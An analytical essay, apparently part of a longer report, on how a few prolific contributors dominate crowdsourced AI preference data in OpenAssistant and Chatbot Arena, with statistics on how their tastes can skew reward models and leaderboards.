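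Lasting differences between people probably explain most of the concentration, and design affects how much those differences influence who contributes. But the first-day evidence comes only from Wikipedia, and someone with a strong initial interest could still need encouragement to stay for years.

### Paid work is concentrated too

A few people also do most of the work when the work is paid, which suggests that enthusiasm isn't the only cause. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed three large jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The most active 20% of workers did 91.8% of the tasks in the job that involved describing images, 90.9% in the one that involved writing questions and answers about images, and 88.9% in the one that involved checking other workers' answers.

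In the image-description job, the average worker put in about two eight-hour days over nine months, while the top 1% put in nearly 45 days each. We calculate from the published averages that this top 1%, about 27 people, did roughly a quarter of the work. Anthropic's 2022 preference data were even more concentrated, with roughly 20 crowdworkers supplying about 80% of the data.

Unequal participation in paid crowdwork has only some of the same causes as in volunteer projects. Mechanical Turk workers can stop whenever they like, as volunteers can, so differences in free time and persistence can affect how much each person does. But they also weigh the pay against other available jobs, and they may leave if they expect the client to reject their work. Hata and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning workers to different acceptance standards. Workers didn't adjust their quality to match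 the standard, but less accurate workers often quit when it was high. An employer can also deliberately concentrate work among a few people, as Anthropic did when it kept working with the prolific crowdworkers it had approved. Volunteer projects can't use wages to keep a particular person or bring back someone who has lost interest.

### The case for a committed core, and against it

A few committed people can be disproportionately valuable to a project. They provide continuity, which Zooniverse's projects would lack if they relied only on one-day visitors. They also have experience. Hata and colleagues found that workers' accuracy barely changed over months of repetitive work, and that their first five tasks predicted the quality of their last 10% of tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. It therefore makes sense for a project to identify good contributors early and rely on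 them.

Experienced contributors also do upkeep that others neglect. *Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods* (2025) examines Wikipedia articles whose quality is low relative to their popularity. More experienced contributors, including those without an account, were more likely to work on these articles, and individuals shifted towards them over time. At Kilonova Seekers, most of the heaviest users were also among the most active in the project's forum, where they answered questions from others. The organisers planned to train some of these users as moderators.

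The objection to unequal participation is partly about power. Shaw and Hill note in *Laboratories of oligarchy* that many successful projects combine very unequal participation with deeply entrenched leadership, and that some openly call their leaders "benevolent dictators for life". The longest-serving members also set the customs. Community Notes writers use the abbreviation "NNN" for "note not needed", and Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that such insider language can put newcomers off. But the top group isn't necessarily closed. Bush reports in *Wikipedia's 1%* that a Purdue University study found a stable hierarchy in which individuals could still move up and down.

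A core can also depend on the crowd more than the crowd's share of the work suggests. Experts on Stack Overflow need questions to answer, and the least active 95% of posters asked 56% of them. Infrequent posters also gave decent answers. Those from the least active half of posters received 2.3 votes on average, compared with 2.9 for those from the top 1%. A project that relies on its core also needs new people to replace those who leave. Of the people who wrote their first community note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

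The argument from experience applies only partly to preference data. A volunteer who classifies a telescope image is right or wrong about whether the light is real, and can become more accurate with practice. Someone who has compared 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers may be better at spotting errors, but that doesn't make their taste in tone or length more representative.

### What makes participation less unequal

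The clearest experimental evidence comes from a study of online discussion by Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse*. The researchers randomly assigned 520 Americans to six private Reddit forums to discuss political topics for four weeks. In some forums, they asked people to stay civil and on topic, and tightened the spam filters. In others, they paid people $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40.

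The appeals to civility didn't bring out the silent members, though there was little hostility to reduce. The payments got more people to join in, but participation remained very unequal, and Oswald concluded that roles in online discussions are "remarkably stable". The payments were well designed to draw in silent members because they rewarded only one comment a day. Paying for every comment would have rewarded the most talkative people most.

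People who had received more upvotes than downvotes from other members were more likely to write the next day, and wrote more. The researchers didn't assign those votes at random, so popular commenters may have been keener to begin with. They suggest thanking people for a first comment and giving newcomers more visibility, which would direct encouragement to those who have contributed least. They also suggest limiting the number of comments per person, which the experiment did not test. Unlike the payments, a limit would reduce the share of the most active people even if nobody else wrote more.

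## OpenAssistant: what its records show about contributors

OpenAssistant did not limit volunteers' total activity. In the collection settings that Kilcher and colleagues list, the only restriction on individual volunteers is a maximum of eight unfinished tasks from the previous five minutes, so someone who kept finishing tasks could continue all day. How much influence this gave them depended on the kind of task, because the project split every conversation among many people and had several people check the same text.

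### One conversation, step by step

OpenAssistant stored conversations as trees. Each tree starts with one volunteer's prompt and branches wherever a message receives more than one reply. An example tree in the documentation for OASST1, the first public release of the data, starts with the question "Why can't we divide by 0?" Two replies explain the reason, and in a follow-up to one of them, someone complains that maths is confusing and brings up irrational numbers.

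So many volunteers wanted to write prompts that the organisers ran a lottery to choose which prompts would become conversations. In OASST1, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees (78%) were single prompts awaiting selection, and only 10,968 trees were complete. Someone who had written 1,000 prompts could therefore expect about 165 complete trees, if their prompts were completed at the average rate. The lottery kept prompt writers from creating too much work for the other volunteers. But a random draw doesn't change anyone's expected share, so a person who wrote 5% of the prompts would still start about 5% of the conversations. The guidelines also asked people not to submit prompts similar to their own earlier ones, but this didn't limit how many they could submit.

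**Review.** The settings changed during the project, but those in the paper required three volunteers to review each prompt and each reply. The acceptance threshold was 0.6, so two favourable reviewers could presumably overrule a third. In the final release, OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, 19,296 of the 208,584 messages (9%) had failed review or been removed, often because of a wrong language tag. Reviewers also rated messages for qualities such as humour and creativity, but the project kept these ratings for later analysis, so a reviewer's main influence was in helping to accept or reject messages.

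A complete conversation tree has about eight messages, so each reply is a small part of one, but a prolific writer could reply in thousands of them. Each reply that passed review entered the dataset word for word. Kilcher and colleagues trained language models on these conversations to predict only the assistant's replies, not the prompts. Long replies gave the models more text to learn from, and the website encouraged length with a progress bar under the text box. Counting words in assistant replies would therefore be better than counting messages for finding out whose writing influenced these models most.

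**Ranking.** At least three volunteers put each set of replies in order of preference, and the software merged their rankings into one.

Volunteer moderators had more power than other contributors. They could delete any message, or every message by one user, at their own discretion. The project banned people caught pasting in ChatGPT's answers and deleted all their contributions. A moderator could therefore remove all of a prolific contributor's work, but counts of messages or rankings would not reflect the moderator's influence.

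### Rankers can be outvoted, but writers stay in the data

A longer version of the division example, in OpenAssistant's guide to the file format, has three replies about irrational numbers. Call them A, B and C. Suppose that two volunteers rank them A, C, B, while a third, who ranks replies every day, prefers the exact reverse: B, C, A. Under the ranked-pairs rule, the software counts the votes for each pair:

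| Pair | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 to 1 | A is ahead |
| A and C | 2 to 1 | A is ahead |
| C and B | 2 to 1 | C is ahead |

These results don't contradict each other, so the consensus is A, C, B. The third volunteer's ranking didn't affect it, and wouldn't affect the consensus on any other set where the other two rankers agreed.

Suppose that a prolific writer wrote B and one reply in each of 500 other sets. Even if the rankers put all 501 replies last, each would still enter the reward model's training as the losing reply in a comparison. This person's writing would appear in that training far more often than anyone else's. Rankings can keep a writer's text out of training only if developers filter by rank. Kilcher and colleagues did this for one of their models, which they trained to imitate only the top-ranked conversations.

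Volunteers who wrote replies influenced OpenAssistant's reward models because the project trained those models on rankings of their replies, whereas OpenAI used rankings of a model's output. If a few volunteers wrote most of the replies, the rankings would cover a narrow range of styles, and the reward model would have to score machine-written answers that might not resemble any of those replies.

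Merging rankings also protects less well against prolific rankers than the example suggests. When two of the three rankers disagree about a pair, the third decides. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. At that rate, someone who ranked every set would decide more than a quarter of the pairs.

A group of frequent rankers with similar tastes could have even more influence. If the group supplies a fraction s of all rankings, and the software picks three rankers for each set at random, the chance that at least two of them belong to the group is

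$$3s^2(1-s) + s^3$$

A group that supplies 20% of the rankings has a majority on only about 10% of the sets, while one that supplies 80% has a majority on about 90%. Merging the rankings therefore reduces the influence of a small group of regulars but increases that of a group that already does most of the ranking.

With only three rankers, the method can also produce ties. If one person ranks the replies A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The software has to skip one of these results, but all three are equally strong, and the paper gives no rule for choosing among them.

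### Points, leaderboards and promised gifts

OpenAssistant's organisers planned to reward activity from the start. Their design slides of 4 January 2023, *Data Collection MVP*, include leaderboards on the website and predate the oldest message in the data, which is from 16 January. In *Open Assistant*, an introduction to the project, the organisers say that the leaderboard will show the most active users and promise "swag" (free merchandise) to the top contributors.

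Volunteers earned points for each task. Writing an assistant's reply earned more than writing a prompt because replies often required research. Points counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, and towards levels that marked people as veterans. Kilcher and colleagues suggested that high levels might one day give volunteers access to more engaging tasks. The platform also recorded streaks of active days, according to *Get Leaderboard*, a technical page from LAION, the German non-profit that started the project.

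These rewards probably affected newcomers and veterans differently. The daily leaderboard gave a newcomer a chance of reaching the top, while the all-time leaderboard and the levels favoured people who had already contributed a lot.

Points depended on other volunteers' judgments as well as on quantity. A writer received many of the points for a reply only if others later ranked it highly, and could lose points if they marked it as spam. This discouraged people from writing lots of poor replies. It also encouraged them to write what the rankers liked, so frequent rankers may have influenced the dataset's text as well as its rankings.

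Moderators had a separate leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they received. Kilcher and colleagues found it useful because there were few moderators for many users. If it added up complaints, prolific contributors would have come to the moderators' attention sooner than less active users who made mistakes at the same rate.

It isn't clear how much the rewards increased concentration, because the project never compared volunteers with and without them. Some concentration was likely anyway, since participation is unequal in other volunteer projects too. Repetitive work may also have discouraged some people. Of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey on the project's Discord chat server, 41% found the tasks repetitive. Kilcher and colleagues expected active contributors to be more likely to answer, so people who had quit out of boredom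 were probably under-represented.

### What the averages hide

More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, or about 46 each on average. Language models wrote 8,576 of the 161,443 messages in OASST1, and volunteers wrote the rest, an average of about 11 each. Volunteers also gave 461,292 quality ratings, or about 34 each on average. These totals do not include a separate count of rankings.

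Perhaps few volunteers completed close to the average of a few dozen tasks. Suppose that the most active 10% did 79% of the work, the average for the Zooniverse projects. Then 1,350 volunteers would have completed about 366 tasks each, and the other 12,150 about 11 each. The overall average would be about four times the average for the less active 90%.

Headcounts can mislead in the same way. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, notes that many preference judgements come from very small pools, such as the 28 annotators of the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. It presents OpenAssistant, with over 13,000 volunteers, as an example of open participation. That fairly describes who could take part, but the effective number of contributors could be far below 13,000.

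Kilcher and colleagues chart contributions per user and write that "a small number of power users contributed a significant proportion of the dataset", which they say people should consider when looking for biases. The text doesn't state what share the most active users contributed, and it gives no median or maximum per user of the kind that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives for its annotators. Kilcher and colleagues add that some users may have entered data automatically, so the largest totals may not reflect human effort.

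The OpenAssistant paper lists as a limitation that unequal participation "likely leads to over-representation" of the most engaged users' values and interests. This is a reasonable inference, but the paper didn't test whether prolific contributors had different preferences or whether the trained models had learned them. It calls for further research into the effect of uneven participation when people have "a clear, general task".

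Clearer tasks leave less room for personal taste. A frequent ranker who followed OpenAssistant's guidelines on accuracy would have little freedom in judging a false statement about irrational numbers, but more in choosing between two correct explanations, one dry and one chatty. Kilcher and colleagues evidently didn't expect the guidelines to remove differences in taste, because they justify using several rankers by citing the "high variance in human preferences".

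### What the public data can and cannot reveal

Nobody appears to have published a count of contributions per person from OASST1 or OASST2, although written messages would be fairly easy to count this way. Each message includes its date, role in the conversation and a code for the user who submitted it. Anyone could group the messages by code and calculate the top share, the Gini coefficient and the effective number of writers.

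A count of messages per contributor would have to leave out the machine-written ones. The documentation's example of one carries a user code, so an analyst could mistakenly credit a person with a language model's text. The count would also need to separate prompts from replies, because the result could depend heavily on which file the analyst used. The full OASST1 file includes all the prompts that were still waiting in the lottery, which make up almost a third of its messages. The file OpenAssistant recommends for training has only the 88,838 messages in finished conversations. Someone who wrote thousands of prompts and few replies could dominate the full file but have a much smaller share of the training file.

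Volunteers and models produced the 161,443 messages of OASST1 in about three months, up to 12 April 2023. By 5 November, almost seven months later, the total had grown by only about 47,000 and the project was closing. The later messages might have come mainly from regular contributors or from a smaller number of newcomers, and the dates and user codes could show which. Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, reports that the organisers could no longer justify the effort of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams, so at least one safeguard against bad contributions, moderation, took a lot of effort to maintain.

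The public files do not show how many judgments each person made. They give each reply's place in the merged ranking, but not the individual rankings or the codes of the people who made them. Ratings appear only as averages, such as a quality score of 0.416 from three people. LAION's *Data Schemas*, which sets out the project's data formats, likewise describes a ranking as a conversation followed by replies in order of preference, with no field for the ranker.

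Outside researchers cannot calculate what share of the rankings came from the most active 1% of rankers, or check whether frequent rankers preferred different replies from everyone else. They cannot limit each ranker's votes and merge the rankings again to see what changes, or distinguish a unanimous ranking from one in which two people outvoted a third. People who only rated or ranked leave no user code, so counting the codes in the files would understate the number of contributors.

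OpenAssistant's leaderboard system recorded separate totals for each user's prompts, replies, labels and rankings, and a single request could return up to 10,000 users. Publishing those totals without names would have let readers calculate the share of each kind of work done by the most active contributors, but not compare the most active rankers' preferences with everyone else's.

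## Chatbot Arena: how votes are spread over voters

By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had collected 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each, according to Chiang and colleagues. They estimate that more than a million people had visited the site by March, so only about one visitor in eleven had ever voted. The site also lets people chat with a model without voting.

The platform has grown much larger since then, and in January 2026 it changed its name from LMArena to Arena. In June its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*. These figures can't be used to calculate votes per voter, because the votes have accumulated since 2023, while the visitor figure covers one month and presumably includes many people who never vote. Arena's news page nevertheless describes the 10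 million as the users who contributed those votes, which would make about eight votes each. The older average of 2.7 votes per voter is more informative because it comes from a count of voters.

### What an average of 2.7 allows

A low average is compatible with a heavy tail, because the many people who vote once or twice pull it down. If every user had voted two or three times, for an average of 2.7, the most active 1% would have cast about 1.1% of the votes, and the effective number of contributors would have been about 87,500. The average would also be 2.7 if 900 users, 1% of the total, had voted 100 times each and everyone else once or twice. Those 900 would have cast 37% of the votes, and the effective number would have been about 6,400.

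It does set a ceiling on concentration, though, since everyone who counts as a voter has cast at least one vote. If the average is m, the most active fraction q of voters can have cast at most

$$1 - \frac{1-q}{m}$$

of the votes. With an average of 2.7, that is 63% for the top 1% and 67% for the top 10%. In each of the seven Zooniverse projects, the top 10% did at least 71% of the work, so Chatbot Arena's votes were less concentrated by this measure. However, the platform's early figures counted IP addresses, not people, so the real concentration could have been higher.

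### The release that identified voters

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) contains 33,000 conversations with votes from over 13,000 users, collected between April and June 2023. Each record includes an anonymised user ID, so outsiders can count votes per voter.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, used this release to test a ranking method that also estimates how reliable each voter is. The method needs many votes from each person, so they kept only the 42 voters who had cast at least 50 votes. These voters averaged 102.88 votes each. The figures imply that about 0.3% of the voters cast 13% of the votes, while everyone else averaged 2.2. Excluding light voters may make the reliability estimates more stable, but it also means the ranking is based on the votes of only 42 people.

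The top 1% of voters, about 130 people, consists of the 42 and the next 88, each of whom cast between three and 49 votes. Together they cast between 14% and 26% of the votes. The effective number of voters was at most about 2,100, and it would be lower if some of the 42 voted far more than others. Voting was substantially concentrated, but much less so than in a project where a handful of people do most of the work.

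The release covers only the platform's first three months. Regular voters have had years to add votes since then, but the number of voters has also grown. LMSYS reported 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses in July 2023, an average of 2.8 per address. Six months later, with nearly five times as many users, the average was almost the same. Most of the early voters had apparently stopped after a few votes or come back under new addresses.

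### Later releases leave out the voter

In May 2024, LMSYS (2024) released over 55,000 more conversations with votes. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024), which uses this release, describes each record as a prompt, two answers, the names of the two models and the vote. The records have no voter ID. The paper adds that no existing study describes how an average user of such a platform behaves.

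In a policy dated 27 May, LMArena (2025) promised to publish all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July onwards, with the model names. These data are enough to recalculate the ranking, but not to calculate how many votes each person cast.

The July 2025 release of 140,000 conversations has a code for each session but not for each voter. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, used about 89,000 comparisons from it to argue for several rankings instead of one. Since they had no voter codes, they treated each vote as a separate user. They conclude that a small collection of models would serve most voters reasonably well, but their analysis shows this only for votes. If a few people cast many of the votes, a collection could match the preferences in most votes while serving most voters poorly.

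The session codes give some information about repeated voting. After each vote, the site draws two new models, and the same person can continue the conversation and vote again. LMArena (2025) found that around 70% of votes were the first in their session, which implies an average of about 1.4 votes per session. The longest session had 118 votes. A session probably belongs to one person, but one person can have any number of sessions, so the most active voters may have cast more votes than these figures show.

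LMArena counted every vote when it calculated the leaderboard, but used only the first vote from each session when it described the prompts' topics and languages, to avoid over-representing long sessions. Including later votes in the leaderboard lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

In later rounds, the models also receive the earlier answers as context, and LMArena found that Gemini models did better when that context came from other Gemini models. The context probably explains part of the change in Gemini's results, and voters' tastes may explain some of the rest. Researchers can't separate the two without voter codes, so the change doesn't show that persistent voters dislike Gemini.

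### A test case: 3D Arena

*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) gives more detail about voters than Chatbot Arena does. It describes a similar website for AI systems that turn a picture into a three-dimensional object. Visitors log in with an account, so voter counts don't depend on IP addresses. The pictures come from a fixed set of 100, so voters judge the objects without having to write prompts.

By 30 May 2025, 8,096 users had cast 123,243 votes, with a mean of 15.2 votes per user and a median of 8. Ebert reports that 61.6% of users cast 1 to 10 votes, 34.7% cast 11 to 50, and 3.7% cast more than 50. He considers this a healthy pattern that shows broad engagement rather than "concentration among a few 'super voters'".

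The exact share of votes cast by the top 3.7% of users, about 300 people, can't be calculated from these figures. It would be lowest if each of them had cast 51 votes, the minimum for the group. Together they would then have cast 15,300 votes, or 12% of the total, and the other users would have averaged 14 votes each.

The top 300 users' share would be highest if everyone else had cast the fewest votes consistent with the figures. Then about half of all users would have cast one vote each. The remaining 940 or so in the lowest group would have cast eight each, which keeps the median at 8, and the 2,809 in the middle group would have cast 11 each. These users would together have cast about 42,500 votes, leaving 80,800, or 66%, for the top 300.

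So the top 3.7% of voters cast between 12% and 66% of the votes. If the lowest group averaged six votes and the middle group 20, the top group's share would be 30%. Ebert may be right that no small group dominates, but we can't tell from the published bins, because the highest has no upper limit. The bins are even consistent with a single account casting more than half of all the votes. That surely didn't happen, but publishing the largest number of votes from any one user would have ruled it out.

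3D Arena's fraud check doesn't show how votes are spread over voters either. It compares each account's votes with the consensus and flags accounts whose level of disagreement would have a probability below 0.00001 by chance, which led to 31 accounts being flagged. If users normally agree with the consensus 70% of the time, someone who disagreed every time would need to cast ten votes to be flagged. The check therefore works best on active accounts, but it detects unusual opinions, so a very active voter who agrees with the consensus would pass.

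The average of 15.2 votes is more than five times Chatbot Arena's. Choosing between two objects is quicker than writing a prompt and reading two answers, which may encourage people to continue. But part of the difference may come from counting accounts instead of IP addresses.

### Which rules spread the votes over more people?

Arena has introduced many rules about which votes to accept or count. Most remove votes that look careless, repetitive or automated, and do not directly affect how many votes each person casts.

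Chiang and colleagues devised a test for anomalous users, which they applied to IP addresses. It compares a new voter's choices with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. Each choice gets a p-value, which is roughly the proportion of earlier votes that favoured the second model at least as strongly. If only 10% of earlier voters preferred the second model, a new vote for it has a p-value of about 0.1, while a vote for the first model has a p-value of 1. The test then combines the p-values from the person's first j votes:

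$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j} \log p_i$$

A high total means the person has made too many unusual choices to be explained by chance. After ten votes, the threshold is about 35 at the stricter of the two settings Chiang and colleagues tried. Each vote for a model that only 10% of people preferred adds 4.6, so eight such votes out of ten would be enough to flag someone, but seven would not. The test checks each user at five random points during their first 100 votes, so that users can't plan around it.

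In a small trial, Chiang and colleagues selected 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes each. The stricter setting flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one ordinary user. They describe this as a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure is the proportion of flagged users who were anomalous. The test missed the other 12 anomalous users, mostly because they behaved normally some of the time.

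Someone with ordinary tastes could vote thousands of times without failing this test, but someone with sincere but unusual tastes becomes easier to flag with every vote. If Arena removes flagged voters, the prolific voters who remain will tend to agree with the majority, but they will still cast just as many votes. The same probably applies to a filter that Arena introduced in September 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the filter removes the votes of users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns" because Arena considers their choices arbitrary.

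Since July 2025, Arena has also limited how many votes it keeps on the most common 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. This reduces the influence of a person who types "hi" over and over, but it can also discard votes from many people who each typed it once, so fewer people may be represented.

Chatbot Arena's closest rule to a cap on individual voters is a daily limit on votes from each IP address. Zhao and colleagues mentioned it in 2024, and LMArena listed it in the 2025 policy as a protection against abuse, without saying what the limit was. A daily limit spreads votes over more people only if it is low enough to restrict sincere enthusiasts. Even then, it doesn't cap their totals over time, since a limit of 20 votes a day would still allow 7,300 a year.

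It isn't clear whether the limit still exists. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, doesn't mention it, and Arena's *FAQ* in 2026 invites people to submit "as many prompts and votes as you'd like". Arena may still block extreme numbers without saying so. The FAQ also says that the more users vote, the more representative the leaderboard becomes. This is true if more people vote, but more votes from the same person make the leaderboard reflect that person's taste more closely.

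Arena originally collected votes on AI-made videos through a server on the chat platform Discord, where people could vote on videos that someone else had requested. Arena revealed the models' names after two votes and counted only the votes cast before that. It has since moved video voting to its own website, a change it announced in March 2026, and now only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

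The old system could give each pair of videos a second judge, but it also let enthusiasts vote on many videos made by others with little effort. Voters must now write their own prompt for each vote, which may slow down the most active voters but also shuts out people who would rather judge than write. Without counts per voter, outsiders can't tell whether votes became more or less concentrated.

**Direct chats.** In March 2026, Arena started to turn 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models, and it has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. This is the change most likely to spread votes over more people, because people in direct chat came to use a particular model and many of them might never have voted otherwise. Arena says the change considerably increased the number of votes per day.

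Arena hasn't said how many new voters there were. It selects sessions rather than people for battles, so someone with 50 direct chats a week would face about five battles, while an occasional visitor might never see one. People can also skip the vote. The new votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat. Arena corrected for both biases when calculating the scores but announced no similar adjustment for people who vote repeatedly.

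### How much a few votes can matter

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for very small sets of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. In a historical set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

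Both decisive votes were upsets, in which the second-placed model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley–Terry model gives upsets a lot of influence because each vote pulls a model's score up or down in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one loss cancels 19 wins.

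This result is a worst case, because the top two models were almost level and Huang and colleagues deliberately looked for the votes that mattered most. Two votes chosen at random would hardly ever change the leader. Rankings that don't rely on volunteers can also be fragile. Removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games changed the top team in a similar ranking. MT-bench, which uses carefully designed questions and expert judges, produced more robust rankings. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%).

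A prolific voter's consistent leaning matters more than any single vote. Someone who prefers short answers, for example, could give terse but weak models many wins over stronger ones. Zhao and colleagues tested a milder case, replacing 10% of the votes in the 2024 release with random ones to simulate bored visitors. Two of the three models they checked moved by five places. That 10% is close to the 13% of votes that 42 people cast in the 2023 release, so a group of that size could plausibly change the middle of the ranking visibly. But the three models appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, and models with more votes should be harder to move.

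Coordinated voting is a separate danger. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million changed the top ranks. The leaderboard's margins of error do little to account for sincere people who vote repeatedly, because they are calculated without regard to who cast each vote.

### How the votes reach training

Arena's votes feed a leaderboard that affects which model people choose, and they also help to train models. Some of the votes used in training come from public releases. LMSYS suggested training with human feedback as a use for the 2023 data, but warned against training chatbots on the data without filtering out offensive material. It released the 2024 data for a competition with $100,000 in prizes, in which entrants had to predict which of two answers a user would prefer, the same task a reward model performs. NVIDIA later trained the reward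 model for Nemotron 3 Nano partly on public Arena votes.

Developers also receive data directly. Under the 2025 policy, a company could ask for conversations that included its own model's answers. After a test of an unreleased model, LMArena would share the results and up to 20% of the votes. The later policy gives no percentage but still provides for sharing conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models.

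Prompts can reach developers even without such an arrangement. When a company runs its model on its own servers, Arena must send it the user's prompt to get an answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that companies with more models on the site, including private test versions, can collect more data this way. The paper also reports fine-tuning a model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. The more Arena data the mixture contained, the more often the model won on ArenaHard, an automatic test whose developers check it against Arena's human votes. Prolific users may therefore influence training through their prompts alone.

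Votes can also influence which models companies release. Companies often test several versions under code names first, and Arena tells users that their feedback can affect which ones go forward. A frequent voter therefore helps choose between finished models, even if no developer trains on that person's votes.

Arena removes identifying details before it shares this data, which protects voters but can hide who voted repeatedly. With the 2025 public release, developers could keep just one vote from each session, but they couldn't limit the number of votes from someone who came back every day.

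## How a prolific contributor's taste enters a reward model

Unequal participation distorts a reward model more the more closely contributors' activity is related to their tastes. If the most active contributors had the same tastes as everyone else, their extra labels would only repeat the preferences already present in the other labels.

Suppose that K people take part. Person i gives $n_i$ labels and prefers the longer of two answers in a fraction $\theta_i$ of them. The per-person average, $\bar\theta$, counts every contributor once. The per-label average counts every label once, so it is the sum of $n_i\theta_i$ divided by the sum of $n_i$. Dividing both sums by K turns the lower one into the mean number of labels, $\bar n$, and the upper one into the mean of $n_i\theta_i$. By the definition of covariance, that second mean equals $\bar n\,\bar\theta + \operatorname{Cov}(n_i,\theta_i)$.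 It follows that

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i\theta_i}{\sum_i n_i} - \bar\theta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_i,\theta_i)}{\bar n}$$

The covariance is positive if more active contributors tend to like long answers more than others do, and negative if they tend to like them less. If it is zero, the two averages are the same, however unequal the contributions are.

With two groups of contributors, the formula becomes simpler. The gap is the prolific group's share of the labels minus its share of the people, multiplied by the difference between the groups' average tastes. For any other mix, we can rewrite it using the effective number of contributors:

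$$\text{gap} = \rho \, s_\theta \sqrt{\frac{K}{N_{\text{eff}}} - 1}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between activity and taste, and $s_\theta$ is the standard deviation of people's tastes. A given correlation moves the average more when labels are more concentrated. If everyone gives the same number of labels, the square root is zero. In the earlier example, where ten of 1,000 people give 1,000 labels each and the rest give ten each, the square root is about 5. If tastes in that example have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a correlation of only 0.1 moves the average by about 10 points.

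The correlation can also arise by chance. Suppose that activity and taste are unrelated in the general public, so the ten prolific people are effectively a random draw. Ten people are too few for individual differences in taste to average out, and the gap between the two averages would typically be about 3 points in either direction. A dataset 100 times larger with the same proportions would have 1,000 prolific people, and the chance gap would be about 0.3 points. A gap that exists because enthusiasts have different tastes would not shrink as the dataset grew.

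### A preference that reverses

Length is a realistic test case because the amount of detail in a response often contributes to disagreement between annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled disagreements from two preference datasets and found that the amount of detail played a part in 38% of one sample and 44% of the other.

Suppose that the ten prolific people prefer the longer answer 80% of the time, and the other 990 prefer it 40% of the time. The prolific group gives 8,000 labels for long answers and the others give 3,960, so about 60% of the 19,900 labels favor the longer answer. If each person counted equally, the average would be about 40%.

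The Bradley–Terry model converts a rate p into a score difference of log(p/(1 − p)). A reward model whose only input is length would therefore score the long answer 0.41 higher if trained on the labels as they stand, even though 99% of the contributors have the opposite preference. If every person counted equally, it would score the long answer 0.39 lower.

The ten people could reverse the result with weaker tastes. Since they supply half of the labels, the per-label rate passes 50% once they prefer long answers about 60% of the time. If they prefer them 80% of the time, they need to supply only a quarter of the labels. The 42 most active voters in Chatbot Arena's 2023 release cast about 13% of the votes, so a similar difference in taste would have raised the average there from 40% to 45% without reversing the result.

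### More labels without more people

So far the example has treated each person's taste as known. In practice a dataset is a sample, and its margin of error depends on how many people are in it as well as how many labels. Each label reflects the contributor's general taste plus whatever was particular to that occasion. Let τ² be the variance of taste between people, σ² the variance of labels within a person, and N the number of labels. If the contributors are a random sample and their activity is unrelated to their taste, the variance of the per-label average is

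$$\frac{\tau^2}{N_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

The second term is the usual one, and it shrinks with every label. The first comes from weighting each person's taste by their share of the labels, $n_i/N$. If tastes are independent, their weighted average has variance $\tau^2/N_{\text{eff}}$, because the squared weights sum to $1/N_{\text{eff}}$.

For a yes-or-no choice, τ² and σ² add up to p(1 − p), or 0.24 when the average rate is 40% or 60%. Suppose τ² is 0.04, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people, so σ² is 0.20. With 19,900 labels and an effective number of 39, the standard error is 0.032. Treating the labels as independent would give √(0.24/19,900), or 0.0035, which is too small by a factor of about nine. The 19,900 labels are only as informative as about 230 labels from 230 different people.

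Extra labels can make the estimate worse. If each of the ten prolific people gave 2,000 labels instead of 1,000, the dataset would grow by half, but the standard error would rise from 3.2 to 4.2 points because the average would depend more heavily on those ten people.

Statisticians deal with this by clustering standard errors by person. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents act within EU law, uses a formula that is easy to adapt to labels. It needs the correction because its 600 requests are variations on 60 originals. With $y_i$ equal to 1 if label i favours the longer answer and 0 otherwise, the formula is

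$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{\text{people}}\;\sum_{i \neq j}(y_i - \bar y)(y_j - \bar y)$$

The inner sum runs over all pairs of labels from the same person. If someone's labels tend to fall on the same side of the overall average, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. A person with ten labels adds 90 products and a person with 1,000 adds 999,000, so the correction comes almost entirely from prolific contributors.

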